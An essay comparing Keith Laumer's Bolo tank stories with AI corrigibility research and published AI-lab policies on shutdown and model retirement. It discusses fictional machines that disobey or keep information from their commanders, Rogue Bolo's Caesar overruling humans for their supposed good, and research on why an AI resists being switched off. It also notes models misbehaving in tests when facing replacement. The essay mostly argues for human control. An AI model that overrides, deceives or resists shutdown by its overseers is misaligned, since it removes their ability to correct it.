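"The Last Command" is uncomfortable to compare with "Combat Unit", whose machine also wakes after a very long time, cannot reach its Commander, refuses to listen to a strange voice, breaks out and leads an attack on a settlement. Laumer presents this as a triumph. The tank in "The Last Command" does nearly the same thing for nearly the same reasons, and the main difference is who lives in the settlement. The Mark XXXI in "Combat Unit" has better evidence, because it has overheard its captors talking, but the two machines share the same values, and those values don't require a tank to check that the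 war is still on.

The city also survives partly by luck. A tank that obeys only voices it accepts is safe from impostors, but it also shuts out the engineers and everyone else with a good reason to stop it. The people it does accept grow old, and eventually there may be nobody left who can give it orders. If the spaceport had come ten years later, Sanders might well have been dead. The machine in "Combat Unit" has the opposite weakness, because it accepts a recorded code that anyone, including an enemy, might have copied.

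The tank could have learned this loyalty from people rather than having it built in, because learned loyalty can also last. The Japanese officer Hiroo Onoda learned his from other people, and he went on fighting in the Philippines for 29 years after the Second World War. He dismissed the leaflets announcing peace as enemy tricks, and he and his companions killed a number of islanders. He gave up only in 1974, when his former commanding officer came and relieved him of duty in person.

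### The town mascot

In "A Relic of War", which Drake (2002) reprints in full in *Dogs of War*, people misjudge a machine, the reverse of the mistake in "The Last Command". Bobby is a Mark XXV that has stood in the jungle of a remote planet for eighty-five years, and for nearly thirty of them it has been the property and pet of a small town. The men splash whiskey on its cannon and ask what kind of boy it is, and it answers that it is a good boy. Crewe, a government disposal officer, arrives to knock out what remains of its computing center, because he thinks anything might set off its battle reflexes. The mayor, Blauvelt, refuses to allow it. To show how harmless Bobby is, he tells it to fire and lights his cigar from the small flame that comes out of the gun.

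Later Crewe shows some boys his command transmitter, which he uses to give orders to fighting machines, and briefly switches it on. Bobby starts to move. It crosses the town, crushing a boardwalk and a fence but clearing the corner of a building by inches, and ignores Blauvelt, who runs after it shouting at it to stop. The two men follow it into the jungle by car. When a blast overturns the car, Crewe assumes that Bobby has fired on them. In fact, an enemy machine left over from the war has detected the transmitter's signal and come looking for its source. Bobby drives between the men and the enemy machine, advances into its fire and crushes it. Bobby then reports that it is down to 9.6 percent of its base capability and is awaiting orders.

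Both men were wrong about Bobby. Blauvelt thought it did what it was told, but it had only ever obeyed him in small matters. Crewe knew it could still fight, but he mistook a rescue for a rampage and would have stopped it if he had got close enough in time. Bobby had not told anyone where it was going, and until the last minute its behavior could have meant either. When a machine acts on its own judgement, the people around it may have to decide whether to stop it before they can find out what it is doing.

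The town awards Bobby a medal, with a ten-piece band and a picnic for all 342 inhabitants. That night Blauvelt, who had refused to let Crewe touch the tank, tells Crewe he has to shut it down because the town can't have "a live killer" in its square. Crewe had come to do that, but he orders Blauvelt out of the room. He then takes his transmitter and goes to the square anyway.

Bobby has already worked out that it is no longer useful as an engine of war. Crewe agrees, having searched for a thousand miles around and found no other working enemy machine. He even points out that Bobby could run him over and hide in the jungle, perhaps for centuries. Bobby declines because another man would eventually come, and it prefers to "cease now, at the hands of a friend".

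The mayor makes the decision, and Crewe carries it out with Bobby's consent. The mayor's fear is understandable, since he has just watched a tank ignore his order and then destroy something. But the enemy that set Bobby off is gone, so this is probably the safest night in eighty-five years to leave it alone. Bobby consents because it has no work left. Weber thinks Bolos accept their destruction calmly because they never forget that they are machines, while the humans who have to destroy them feel that they are committing murder. Bobby's talk of its usefulness supports Weber's view. The word "friend" fits that view less well, since a machine that thought of itself purely as equipment would not mind who switched it off.

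Bobby's identity as a soldier seems very deeply rooted. When Crewe says goodbye to "Bobby", it corrects him and gives its unit number. If Bolos took on the character of the people around them, thirty years as a pet should have given it the character of a mascot. Either someone built in its identity as a soldier, or Bobby learned it so early that nothing later could change it.

One of Bobby's remarks is harder to explain as part of a design. Bobby says of the machine it has crushed, "It was true to its duty." An army wants its tanks to be loyal to their own side, but it has no obvious use for a tank that admires the enemy's loyalty. Bobby's makers gave it loyalty as a value, and it may have come to admire that value in others by itself. This is a single line, and someone could have taught Bobby chivalry toward enemies, which is an old military custom. Still, the remark is a better candidate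 for an emergent value than anything in "The Last Command".

### Serving people who have not asked

If Bobby had stopped when Blauvelt shouted, the enemy machine would probably have come on into the town. Bobby served the mayor's interests by disobeying him. Obeying people usually serves their interests, since they mostly ask for what they think is good for them. Obeying and serving differ more in Laumer's two stories from 1986.

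Caesar, the machine in "Rogue Bolo", is the pride of an Empire that rules a future Earth. Brown describes the story as a satirical farce told in letters, notes and transcripts, in which Caesar is nearly omnipotent and much brighter than the people. It quickly concludes that it can't trust its masters, and it deals with an alien threat in its own way. Brown stresses that it stays loyal to humanity's better interests throughout. Awful Agent's page gives a colder account, in which the Bolos attack the invaders with a plan that "doesn't take humanity into account". Brown is the better guide because that page is advertising, but the two descriptions may not conflict, since Caesar can care about people's welfare even if it doesn't care about their opinions.

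Fans have wondered why Caesar doesn't tell its commanders about the aliens. The question matters beyond the plot, because a machine that reports a danger, argues its case and meets with a stupid refusal has a much better excuse for disobeying than one that never asks. Caesar may be right that its masters would have bungled things, but by keeping quiet it denies them the chance to find a mistake in its reasoning.

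In "Final Mission" the machine has the opposite sort of commander, one it likes but who can't do the job. According to *Bolos*, a small boy, Dub, and his older friend Mick sneak into the ramshackle shed that serves as a war museum on a backwater planet. They accidentally wake a Bolo, JNA or Johnny, and Dub becomes its commander. Spider-like aliens, the Deng, are invading in breach of the treaty that ended the last war. The officials in charge are corrupt and the militia is inept. The useful adult is General Henry, a great strategist who is now a forgotten derelict.

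Dub really is Johnny's commander, but a commander needs to know what a tank can do and what an order will lead to, and a small boy knows neither. Like a babysitter, Johnny should take the child's wishes seriously but keep them from getting him killed. Neither *Bolos* nor Brown mentions a disastrous order from Dub, so Laumer seems to have avoided the hard version of the problem. Suppose Dub, frightened for Johnny, had told it to stay in the shed. If Johnny obeyed, the aliens would take the town, with Dub in it. If it went out and fought, it would be treating Dub's authority as a courtesy it could withdraw whenever it knew better.

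### Veterans or weapons

Some readers doubt that these stories are really about machines. Drake, who was an army interrogator in Vietnam before he wrote military science fiction, says the three best Bolo stories are "about veterans who happen to be tanks". Weber points out that humans repeatedly betray the Bolos out of greed, cowardice, ignorance or panic, and that the Bolos know this and defend them anyway. He thinks this was at least partly Laumer's comment on how society treated people in uniform in the 1960s and 1970s.

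The plots strongly support this reading. Bobby receives a medal and loses its life on the same day. General Henry fell from power because he refused to burn out the reactors of the Bolo regiments after a war. Sanders, like the tank he stops, lives in dreary retirement until somebody needs him. *Bolos* describes the army's refusal to pay for repairs as an analogy for the public's lack of interest in its veterans.

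In Short SF Reviews' *The Last Command by Keith Laumer*, another reviewer, with drones in mind, reads the story as a warning about autonomous weapons and the danger of leaving them around after a war. The reviewer found the story in an anthology, *The World Turned Upside Down*, and was struck by how differently its editors, including Drake, had read it. The editors wrote about veterans and a soldier's sense of duty, and even had some sympathy for the machines.

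The reviewer thinks the two readings are compatible, and the tank's burial shows how closely they are connected. The army treats the tank shabbily by burying it to save money and telling it nothing. The same decision leaves a loyal, ignorant and working weapon under a future building site. If people had treated the tank as they ought to treat a veteran, including by telling it that the war was over, it would not have marched on the city.

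But the comparison with veterans hides how much more harm a confused Bolo can do. An old soldier who mistakes a city for a fortress endangers the people near him, while a Bolo that does so endangers the city. We can feel sorry for both and still think that the Bolo, unlike the soldier, should have been disarmed. Brown, a retired officer, finds "The Last Command" more moving now than he did in his teens, but he also thinks it shows the danger of giving a machine power over life and death.

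### When the disobedient machine is right

"Rogue Bolo" is poor evidence that a machine should overrule people, because Laumer arranged for Caesar to be right. He made the aliens real and the humans foolish, and he gave the machine nearly unlimited power to fix the situation. People dealing with a real Caesar would not know any of this, only that their largest weapon had stopped taking orders, supposedly for their own good.

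Laumer had already written a counterexample in "The Last Command," whose tank is as certain about its enemy as Caesar is and as devoted to its own side. It could not have discovered its mistake by examining its loyalty, because it was mistaken about who the enemy was. A rule that let Bolos ignore the people in front of them whenever they felt sure would save humanity in Caesar's story and destroy a city in "The Last Command."

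A good record would not settle the matter either. Suppose Bolos were right 95 times out of 100 when they overrode their commanders. An army with a hundred of them, each doing so once, could expect five mistakes, and each mistake might destroy a town. Obedience would also cause disasters, and with commanders as bad as Caesar's there could easily be more than five. The case for disobedience depends heavily on how incompetent the humans are, and because the story is a farce, they are very incompetent. With ordinary officers in charge, Caesar would have done better to tell them about the aliens and see what they said.

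The objection is a good one against "Rogue Bolo" alone, but much weaker against the stories as a group, because anyone who also reads "The Last Command" will get a fair idea of what can go wrong.

### Accepting the off switch

Corrigibility, which Bobby shows when Crewe comes to shut it down, is difficult to build in. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong explained that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Designers could reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses a button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. The machine will try to prevent the press if shutting down is worth less to it than carrying on, and will try to get someone to press the button if shutting down is worth more.

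The researchers examined a scheme that makes the two outcomes worth exactly the same to the machine. It then has no reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to fit one to any new machine it builds. They did not find a complete solution.

A corrigible machine would let the right people stop it even when it thought they were wrong. By this standard Bobby is an easy case, because it agrees with Crewe and accepts shutdown after finishing its work, when it has nothing to gain by carrying on. The buried tank is a hard case, because it still has an order to carry out and believes the enemy is in front of it. The story doesn't show what Bobby would have done if it had calculated that another enemy machine remained, though it ignored the mayor when it did know of one.

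Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct would require roughly this of the company's own models. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

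Caesar could not have followed such a code. A Bolo that did follow it would have halted outside the city in "The Last Command" if it had recognized the engineers as people entitled to stop it, which the buried tank failed to do. But it might also have halted in the square when Blauvelt shouted, and left the town to the enemy machine. Strict obedience therefore carries a risk, but the risk seems worth taking as long as nobody can reliably tell a machine like Caesar from one like the buried tank before it acts.

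Anthropic has dealt with a different part of Bobby's story, the retirement. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model has about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. One reason was that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

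Crewe's last talk with Bobby is a sort of exit interview, and a decent one, although he holds the shutdown transmitter throughout. He means the shutdown to be final, whereas Anthropic could in principle bring a retired model back. "Final Mission" is a good argument for keeping that option, because the Deng return despite the treaty and Johnny is still in the museum to meet them. The tank in "The Last Command" also outlasted its war, with much worse results, after a construction crew accidentally reactivated it. Stored weights are at least safer to keep than a tank, since they can't be reactivated that way.
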